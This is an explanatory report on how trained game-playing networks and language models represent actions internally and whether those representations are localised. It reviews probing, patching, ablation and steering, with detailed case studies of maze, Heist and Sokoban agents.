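# How trained agents and language models represent actions internally, and whether those representations are localised

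## What an action representation is and what it means to localise one

An action representation is an internal state of a neural network or a brain that carries information about an action and that the system uses to produce or understand it. The representation is localised if it sits in a small, identifiable part of the system. The question of where actions are represented comes from the study of the brain, and researchers now ask it about artificial networks that play games, control robots and write text. Artificial networks are much easier to study in practice because a researcher can record every number inside a network, overwrite any of them, and run it again on the same input.

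Whether an action representation is localised depends a good deal on what counts as "the action" and "a part", and researchers use both terms in several ways.

### Agents and their actions

An agent is a system that takes in an observation, picks an action, and then gets a new observation that depends on that action. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on observations. In the systems this report covers, a trained neural network computes the policy, often by giving each available action a probability.

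In a maze game, which is about the simplest case, an action is one step on a grid. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that sees a maze from above and moves towards a piece of cheese. For a robot arm, an action is a set of numbers that fixes how far the arm should travel and turn over the next fraction of a second, and whether the gripper should close. A language model produces only text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it works as an agent, its most important actions are tool calls, which are pieces of text in a fixed format that name a program, such as a search engine, and give the inputs for it. Ordinary software picks up that text and runs the program.

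Researchers looking for "the action" are looking for different things in different systems. The maze network chooses from a handful of moves at each step. A robot's output is continuous, so a movement can be more or less to the left. A tool call spans many tokens, so the decision to make one could exist before its first token appears, while the choice of inputs might form only as the call is generated.

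### Goal, choice, movement and word

Suppose somebody tells a robot arm, "Push the cup to the left." The policy could hold a representation of at least four things.

The goal is the state to bring about, which here is the cup standing further left. The chosen or planned action is the leftward push that the robot is going to make. "Chosen" fits the next action, and "planned" fits a later one. The executed movement is the path the arm actually traces, with its speeds and forces. The word "push" occurs in the instruction whether or not anything moves.

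When a robot is told to push a cup left, its action can vary independently of its goal, the force it uses and the words in the instruction. If a box is in the way, the robot has to lift the cup over it, so the action changes but the goal stays the same. If the cup is full of sand, the robot still pushes it left but with more force. If the instruction changes to "Do not push the cup", the word "push" remains but the robot no longer pushes.

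In ordinary data, though, the four are usually correlated, which is a bigger problem than any technical difficulty. If the cheese lies to the left nearly every time a maze agent goes left, a researcher who finds activity that predicts leftward moves may have found a representation of the cheese's position. That activity would represent the goal, and the next move could be represented elsewhere. Researchers can tell the two apart only when the cheese lies in one direction and the agent moves in another.

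### What a network is made of

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. This report uses "neuron" to mean any single entry in such a list, following *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for finding the causes of a network's behaviour.

In networks that process images, neurons are grouped into channels. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and stores each filter's results in a separate grid, called a channel. About halfway through the maze network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Because each grid keeps the layout of the image, a channel can serve as a map, with high values wherever a certain kind of object appears.

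Language models and many recent robot policies are transformers, which have a different anatomy. For each token, a transformer carries along a vector known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a plain running sum: the vector that stands for the token itself, plus the output of every layer so far. Two kinds of component contribute. An attention head copies information from the residual streams of other tokens, in a language model the earlier ones. An MLP block (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at one position, with no input from other positions. In the simplest notation, layer $\ell$ does this:

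$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + \sum_h \text{head}_{\ell,h} + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Because everything enters by addition, a researcher can subtract one attention head's contribution, or add a vector that no component produced, and let the rest of the computation continue.

Neurons, channels, heads, blocks and layers are all components: the designer of the network put them there. A direction is another sort of thing. It assigns a weight to each neuron in a layer, and the amount of activity along it is the weighted sum

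$$d = \alpha_1 a_1 + \alpha_2 a_2 + \dots + \alpha_n a_n$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The weights are not part of the network. Somebody has to find them, and there are infinitely many directions to choose from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the contrast well: neurons and heads are coordinates of the architecture, whereas features (the properties that directions supposedly stand for) are hypotheses about which variables the model uses.

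One reason to look for directions is that individual neurons are often hard to interpret. The same neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more than two along overlapping directions, which caused some interference. A network that stores features this way will have neurons that take part in many features, and features that involve many neurons. It is less clear how far this result applies to large networks, but *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it as a broad empirical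 observation that behaviours such as refusal lie along roughly linear directions in the residual stream.

The other reason is specific to the residual stream. Rotating its axes, and rotating every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Whether a signal is "in neuron 7 of the residual stream" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The axes inside an MLP block are less arbitrary, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but features don't necessarily line up with neurons there either.

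### Present or used

Networks contain many representations that encode information accurately but have no effect on the network's behaviour. The main methods of the field differ chiefly in whether they can distinguish these from representations that do affect behaviour.

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one, a researcher records activations over many runs, labels each run with the property of interest (say, whether the agent went left), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, point out that where a probe locates the information also depends on how the researcher penalises the classifier's weights. An L1 penalty favours a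 few specialised neurons, while an L2 penalty favours large groups, so a finding that a handful of neurons encode an action could be partly a result of the penalty. They also warn that a probe can memorise its task, and they recommend control tasks to detect this.

Activation patching does test for use. It takes two inputs and three runs. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The third run processes the Colosseum prompt again, except that the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", then that activation carried information that the rest of the model acts on. Mueller and colleagues write the size of such an effect as

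$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of going left, $z$ is the part under test, $z_1$ is its natural value on input $x$, and $z_2$ is the value the researcher replaces it with.

The result of a patch depends on how the two inputs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching into "The Colosseum is in" from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it processes the landmark. Likewise, if two prompts differ both in whether they call for a tool and in their topic, a successful patch could have transferred information about either one.

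Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and checks what the network can no longer do. The average is a slightly better choice, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. But ablation removes everything the component contributed, including what is irrelevant to the question, and it tends to put the network in states that never occur in normal operation. Other components may also compensate, which can make an important component look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that become active only when the usual ones are disabled, and they cite one measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Patching has a related weakness. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the standard estimate of a component's effect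 also contains interactions with the state of other components. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2, an early language model, the estimate missed some components whose importance depended on other components, and it overstated the importance of some others.

Steering goes in the opposite direction: the researcher adds something. The vector to add usually comes from a difference of means, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines as

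$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x)$$

For actions, $D_+$ is a set of cases in which the agent acts, $D_-$ is a set in which it does not, and $a(x)$ is the activation at one chosen place in the network. So $v$ is the mean activation when the agent acts minus the mean when it does not. During a new run, the researcher adds $\alpha v$ at the same place, with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and checks whether the agent acts more often. However, $v$ includes any average difference in activation between the two sets, whatever its cause. For example, if all the cases with a tool call contain numbers and the others do not, $v$ is partly a vector for numbers.

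Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when they do not know in advance what to look for. An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. People or language models then label each dictionary entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. An entry labelled "about to search the web" is a correlational finding, like a probe's result, until someone ablates it or steers with it. Several different dictionaries can also rebuild the same activations about equally well.

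Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort all these methods by the kind of claim they support. Probes and SAEs establish associations, while patching, ablation and steering establish the effects of interventions on the inputs tested. On their account, even a steering vector that works reliably is only a control handle, because it might mix several concepts or act through a route the network does not normally use. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. For example, "encodes" can mean that a probe can recover some information, or that the network depends on that information.

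### Three senses of "localised"

A claim that an action representation is localised can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Localising an action representation can mean finding the layer and position that hold the signal. Researchers usually do this by patching the whole residual stream at one point. The result is coarse because the vector there also contains everything else the network has computed at that point. At the last layer and position of a language model, the result is also trivial, because the next token depends only on that vector and patching it always transfers the output. A patch that fails at layer 10 but works from layer 15 onwards is informative.

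Localisation can also mean that the signal is in a particular component (a neuron, channel, head or block). *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) describes an older translation system in which changing one neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from feminine ("las partes interesadas") to masculine ("los partidos interesados"). Boleda notes that a small unit with this kind of causal role need not be the only one involved.

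The remaining sense is that the signal lies along a direction, which may involve every neuron in the layer.

Each sense has three tests. The selectivity test is whether the part is involved in this action and little else. Mini and colleagues tested this in the maze by replacing the activations of certain channels with activations from a different maze, where the cheese was either in the same place or elsewhere. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change the agent's behaviour only when the cheese is elsewhere.

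A part is necessary for an action if the action fails without it, and sufficient if it can bring the action about alone. A part can meet one condition without the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with components A and B that feed into C. If C needs both, corrupting either one in a working run breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one in a broken run achieves nothing, so A and B look necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only one of them, corrupting A does nothing because B still works, but restoring A alone repairs the behaviour. A researcher who runs only one kind of experiment will therefore miss both A and B in one of these cases and find only C. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity. A claim such as "Without this, the agent would have gone right" is about a particular occasion, and they argue that an average effect over many inputs does not establish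 it without further assumptions about what else stays fixed. They do recommend running the experiments in both directions as a practical step.

### An example with two neurons

In a layer with two neurons, the average activations might be 0.6 and 0.8 when the agent is about to go left, and both 0 otherwise. The difference of means is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Later layers measure "go left" as the weighted sum $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two neurons' activations.

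| Intervention on a "go left" run | Activations | Signal along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |
| Zero the first neuron | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| Zero the second neuron | (0.6, 0) | 0.36 |
| Remove the direction | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Steer by adding (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.00 |

Zeroing the first neuron leaves 64% of the signal and zeroing the second leaves 36%, so neither neuron represents "go left" by itself. But moving along the direction can set the signal to any value.

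Suppose further that the agent turns left whenever the signal exceeds 0.5. Zeroing the first neuron now has no visible effect, while zeroing the second stops the turn. A researcher who relied on ablation would report that the second neuron is necessary and the first irrelevant, even though the first supplies more than a third of the signal. Ablation can also disturb other representations. The direction (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to "go left" and might represent something unrelated, such as a wall ahead. Activity along it is normally 0, but zeroing the first neuron raises it to 0.48, which would falsely signal a wall. Steering along (0.6, 0.8) leaves it at 0.

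Real layers have thousands of neurons. In a layer with 4,096, a direction could give each neuron a weight of plus or minus 1/64 and still have a length of 1. Zeroing any single neuron would remove about 0.02% of the signal, and a researcher would have to zero 2,048 of them to stop the agent from turning left. Adding the direction once would double the signal while shifting each neuron by only 1/64. The representation is therefore confined to one direction but spread over every neuron. Knowing this doesn't tell a researcher which components wrote the signal, which could be a single attention head or fifty heads that each add a little.

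Patching along a direction can suggest that the network uses that direction when it doesn't, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose neuron A is 1 before left turns and 0 before right turns, but has no connection to anything later in the network. Neuron B drives left turns in some other situation, but is 0 in both the left run and the right run here. Patching only the activity along the diagonal between them, (0.71, 0.71), from the left run into the right run changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). B is now active, so the agent may well turn left. The diagonal passes the patching test because A supplies the information and B supplies the effect, even though the network doesn't normally use the diagonal to choose. Copying both neurons in full gives (1, 0), so B stays at 0 and the agent still turns right. When patching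 one direction works but patching the whole component that contains it does not, the direction is probably an artefact.

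## Goals and next moves in a maze-solving network

Mini and colleagues found a goal representation inside a trained maze-solving network and used it to send the agent somewhere else. This is an early example of controlling an agent this way, and they believe it was the first in a trained policy network. The network was one of fifteen similar ones that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

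### Cheese or corner

The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The agent appears in the image as a mouse that starts at the bottom left, and it earns a reward only by reaching the cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for that corner was a good start in every maze, so training did little to distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the top right, then look for cheese".

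When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse may have to choose between going to the cheese and going to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some point, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In most of the others it went towards the corner, though it sometimes ended up at neither. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese if the cheese was close to the decision square or to the top right corner. Straight-line distance made a difference even after controlling for the number of steps, which is odd because the mouse has to walk around walls. This suggests that the cheese attracts the mouse more strongly when it is closer in a straight line.

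The network heads for the corner even when there is no cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze, and the network still gave moving up a probability above 80%. In a maze where going left brought the mouse closer to its goal, the network chose left with a probability of 96%, so it doesn't simply prefer moving up. How common such errors are depends partly on the training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly generated grid worlds learned the wrong goal, and that agents were less prone to this when the training method selected for worlds with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible one.

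### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by eye. They moved the cheese around a maze and watched the 128 channels at one layer about halfway through the network. In eleven of them, a patch of positive activity moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are usually around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere.

Trim and Grayston looked for something similar in earlier parts of the network. They found maps of walls, paths and corners in the first convolutional layer and maps of the mouse further on, but no map that was active only at the cheese. The early layers must carry the cheese's position in some form, because the later layers receive the image only through them.

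A channel that follows the cheese might not affect what the mouse does, so Mini and colleagues ran the swap test from the previous section on all eleven channels. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the two mazes had the cheese in different places, and in 11% when they had it in the same place.

Even a channel that tracked the cheese perfectly would not give 100% in the first condition, because the cheese can move without changing which way the mouse should turn. A channel that carried only the cheese's position would give 0% in the second condition, so the eleven channels must also carry a little information about something else, such as the walls.

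A second measurement gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters for the first group and makes almost no difference for the second. But the 0.88% should be close to zero, and it is higher than either figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels that have a large effect on behaviour in general. They also note that the average could reflect either many trivial changes or a few at the squares where the mouse has to choose, so the decision-square test is more informative.

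### Redirecting the mouse

If the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, a false cheese signal should attract the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times the value that real cheese produces there, and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edit's position in the grid. Sometimes it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and went towards the top right.

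To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square of the maze in turn, and recorded the probability that the network gave to each correct step along the shortest route. The score for a square is the geometric mean of these probabilities,

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct action $a_i$ at square $s_i$. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a value of only 1.0 in each, gave 0.695. A subset of seven, which the researchers call the effective channels, came out between the two with a value of 2.3 in each.

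These scores are averages per step, so they are much higher than the chance of completing a whole route. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a pause or a wrong turn only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time, so the gain from editing all eleven channels doubles the chance. The mouse can still arrive after a detour, which the score doesn't count.

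Success also depends heavily on where the target is. With the seven effective channels, the score was roughly 0.9 for squares on the path from the start to the top-right corner, and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from that path. The edits raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance, but worked best where the mouse already tended to go.

### Why "redundant" and "distributed"

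Mini and colleagues describe the goal representation as redundant and distributed because eleven channels all carry the cheese's position. Setting one of them, channel 55, to zero only slightly weakens the mouse's tendency to head for the cheese, so that channel isn't necessary, even though editing it is often enough to redirect the mouse.

The goal representation is distributed because the eleven channels do not hold all of the network's information about the cheese. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more reliably than any of the edits did, and the researchers conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. Everything the later layers receive passes through the 128 channels at this layer, so any further information about the cheese must be in the other 117, in a form that is harder to see. This argument is not conclusive, because one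 very large number in an otherwise normal grid is a poor imitation of the activity that real cheese causes, and the edits could be weaker for that reason alone.

The goal representation is thus localised to a group of eleven channels, about 9% of those at one layer, rather than to any single channel. The eleven are not all interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 steers the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

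### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the network along a direction that involves all 32,768 activations at the layer. To compute this "cheese vector", they ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, ran it again on the same maze without the cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted the cheese vector from the network's activations at every step the mouse took.

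Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese is bound to work at the starting square, because it gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. Elsewhere in the maze the activations are different, so the outcome is not guaranteed. Over 100 mazes, the subtraction reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. A random vector of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect isn't just the result of disturbing the network.

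The evidence fits a vector that means "there is cheese here" better than one that represents a general desire for cheese. Adding the vector, instead of subtracting it, does not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly, which is what we would expect if the network already registers the cheese. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image.

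The researchers also made a vector for the top-right corner. They altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into that corner, and took the difference in activations between the altered maze and the original. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects. Researchers have since used vectors of this kind to steer language models.

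### Channels for the next move

The cheese channels encode a location, which the network must then convert into a move. Later work on the same network found that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to directions of travel, and these probably represent the result of that conversion. The search began with two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed greatly between them. Its total activity is high when the route to the cheese leads up, and channel 73's is high when the route leads right. Other channels correspond to left, down, or a mixture such as "down or left". The high values occur only around the mouse's position, as expected for a signal about the next move. These channels cover a single step, whereas *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes channels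 for whole future paths in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

The direction channels also help to show where the wrong goal enters. At decision squares where channel 73 was strongly active, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, both when the cheese was in the top-right block, as in training, and when it was elsewhere. With the cheese in the block, every move right was towards the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went right towards the cheese in only 33% of cases, and right along the route to the corner in the other 65%. So the final layers respond to the channel in the same way in both sets of mazes, but the channel reliably points to the cheese only when the cheese is in the block.

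An ablation confirmed that channel 121 influences the mouse's moves. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake, the unmodified network reached the cheese 40% of the time. Setting channel 121 to zero raised this to 52%. The experimenter chose mazes in which a push upwards does harm, and the same ablation would presumably reduce success in ordinary ones. Channel 121 also doesn't fully explain the mouse's choice of move. In one of the original pair of mazes, zeroing the sixteen most important channels changed the action probabilities considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

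The two sets of results narrow down where the error occurs. The cheese channels halfway through the network track the cheese even in places where it never appeared during training, so a failure to detect the cheese does not explain the error. By the last convolutional layer, the direction channels often point to the corner instead. The corner vector works at the same halfway layer as the cheese vector, so information about both destinations is probably available there, and the network probably selects one of them between that layer and the last convolutional layer. Nobody has yet traced the connections that make this selection.

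### A belief about the cheese or a goal

Mini and colleagues call the activity in the cheese channels a goal representation. An obvious objection is that channel 55 might encode only where the cheese is. That would be a belief, and the goal of reaching the cheese would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in the weights of later layers that turn the cheese's location into movement. Editing channel 55 would then redirect the mouse by changing its belief about where the cheese is, while leaving its goal the same.

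One could argue that belief and motivation can't be separated at this level of detail. Any motivation must consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations, and "cheese-seeking" is just a name for the whole computation that draws the mouse to the cheese. Channel 55 is part of that computation, so editing it edits the motivation. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but the distinction matters in practice. In a more capable agent, one belief can feed into many plans, so changing it would have effects that are hard to predict. Controlling such an agent would require finding the part that determines what its beliefs are used for.

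The existing evidence favours the view that the channels represent where the network believes the cheese is, rather than where the mouse should go. Subtracting the cheese vector has an effect similar to hiding the cheese, and adding it does not increase the mouse's interest in the cheese. When Mini and colleagues copied in the channels from a maze whose cheese was far from the top right, the mouse tended to ignore the position they marked. If the channels represented where to go, the mouse should have followed them more reliably.

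To tell a belief channel from a goal channel, an experimenter would need an agent that sometimes has to avoid the cheese. It could be trained to reach the cheese when the maze has a blue border and avoid it when the border is red. A belief channel would mark the cheese under both borders, so a false signal in it would attract the mouse under the blue border and repel it under the red one. A goal channel would mark the cheese only under the blue border, and a false signal in it would attract the mouse under either. The original network can't provide this test because, in its training, locating the cheese was useful only for reaching it.

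### Several targets in one game

A follow-up study used another game, Heist, in which the agent sees several objects and pursues them in order. It has to collect up to three keys (blue, then green, then red), which open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, and looked for separate channels for each object. They mostly found the same channels responding to all of them, at different strengths. When they put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and had the agent walk the same route, the channels' average activity differed in overall level but rose and fell almost identically for all four objects, with correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

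This led the researchers to try steering the agent by shifting every activation in the fourth convolutional layer by the same amount. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, the agent normally went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. They suggest that strongly negative activity marks the regions the agent has yet to visit and fades as the agent collects each object. Raising every activation would then make the game look further advanced than it is, so the agent would move on to the next key. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain the red key result.

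A more careful intervention supports the claim about regions. The researchers set the activity in three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so the result is less likely to be an artefact than the one from adding a large constant. As in the original maze, the intervention acts on a location, and the agent's preference among objects seems to be represented elsewhere.

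Probes on the third convolutional layer of the Heist network identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy, but the direction of travel with only 63.6%. In the second of the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones, accuracy fell to 76.8% for the target and rose to 67.3% for direction. This fits a network that computes its target first and then its direction, although the rise in direction accuracy is small. The 99.3% is also weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. In normal play, the keys still in the maze determine which object comes next, so a probe could identify the target by detecting which keys are left.

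Most of the Heist results come from one small network at one point in its training, so they can't show that agents with several targets generally use the same channels for different targets. They do show that a maze-solving network doesn't need dedicated channels for each target. A researcher looking in the Heist network for a "green key channel" like the cheese network's channel 55 would mostly find channels that also respond to the other objects.

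## Future moves stored in a Sokoban-playing network

Networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban store routes many moves long. Researchers can read these routes from individual channels and partly explain how the networks build them.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and open squares and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in a playing area of eight by eight squares.

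### A network with no built-in planner

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. Unlike some game-playing programs, such as MuZero, DRC does not contain an explicit model of its environment or a procedure that searches through possible futures in it. Training only adjusts its weights so that it collects more reward. It gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step.

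DRC's first layers turn the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. Three recurrent layers follow, with 32 channels each. A recurrent layer keeps its activations, called its hidden state, and updates them, so it can carry information from one move to the next. The network runs through these three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. In each update, a kernel (a convolutional filter, here a three-by-three table of weights) computes a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours.

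DRC behaves as if it plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7% when it is shown the first image of a level ten times before it has to move. But a network using a large collection of rules of thumb might also do better with extra time, so this doesn't settle whether DRC forms a plan.

### Probing for the future of each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two concepts at every square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a board only after watching the rest of the game. Both concepts describe planned actions, whereas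 the location of a target is part of the goal.

The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at one square of one layer. Larger ones also used the eight squares around it. The baselines were the same kinds of probe trained on the raw board. On most boards, most squares have the value "never", so the probes' score was macro F1, which gives all five values equal weight. The probes on the network's activations did far better than the baselines at all three layers. Adding the neighbouring squares barely helped these probes, although it helped the baselines a good deal. The network therefore stores information about a square's future mostly at that square's own position in the hidden state.

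The researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In another test, the researchers kept the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks.

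To find out whether the agent uses this information, the researchers steered it with the probes' weights. A probe has 32 weights for each value of a concept, and they added the weights for one value to the 32 activations at a chosen square.

The researchers built 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight orientations) in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push the last box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and wrote the direction that starts the long route onto one square. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with those for random vectors of similar length.

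| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation above 30 percentage points at every layer for the agent's path. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short path can sometimes make the agent take the long one. The box edits at layer 3 are the most convincing result, because random vectors hardly ever produced the long path there.

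Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during early training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode both concepts well. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the network uses the extra time to improve its plan.

### Channels that stand for directions

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* studies a separately trained DRC without using probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by eye and labelled 75 of them.

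| Group | What strong activity marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The next move, at the agent's own square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The next move, across the whole board | 4 |
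| Objects | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | No clear pattern | 21 |

The path channels are the 59 in the first three groups. Each direction has several, partly because they cover different stretches of the future. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict those from about ten to fifty steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. The matching short-term channel becomes active only after that.

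Several groups of channels turn the plan for the boxes into the agent's next move. Agent-movement channels copy the box plan, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. They also store the agent's path between pushes. Local next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square. Pooled next-action channels spread that move over the whole board, and the output layers read it from these pooled channels.

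The researchers tested whether the path channels store the plan by erasing the channels' memory. At each step they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The network still solves some levels, presumably because it can rebuild part of its plan from the current board at every step.

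They also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Editing the pooled next-action channels worked 99.7% of the time, and editing the local ones worked 98.9% of the time. This is a good check on the labels but not very surprising, since these channels are so close to the output. The 86.3% success rate for box-movement channels is more informative because they are further from the output. Editing agent-movement channels worked only 53.2% of the time, but the test included moves when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect the next action only when it isn't.

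Steering with probes scored 82.5% for box movements and 20.7% for agent movements. Steering with channels scored much higher for agent movements, but its advantage for box movements was within the margins of error. The researchers attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight they also give to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### How the network builds a route

Because the plan is in identifiable channels, the researchers could directly examine the weights that connect those channels. The network starts a route from both ends. Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate path channels on a few squares next to them, which gives the network possible first and last pushes.

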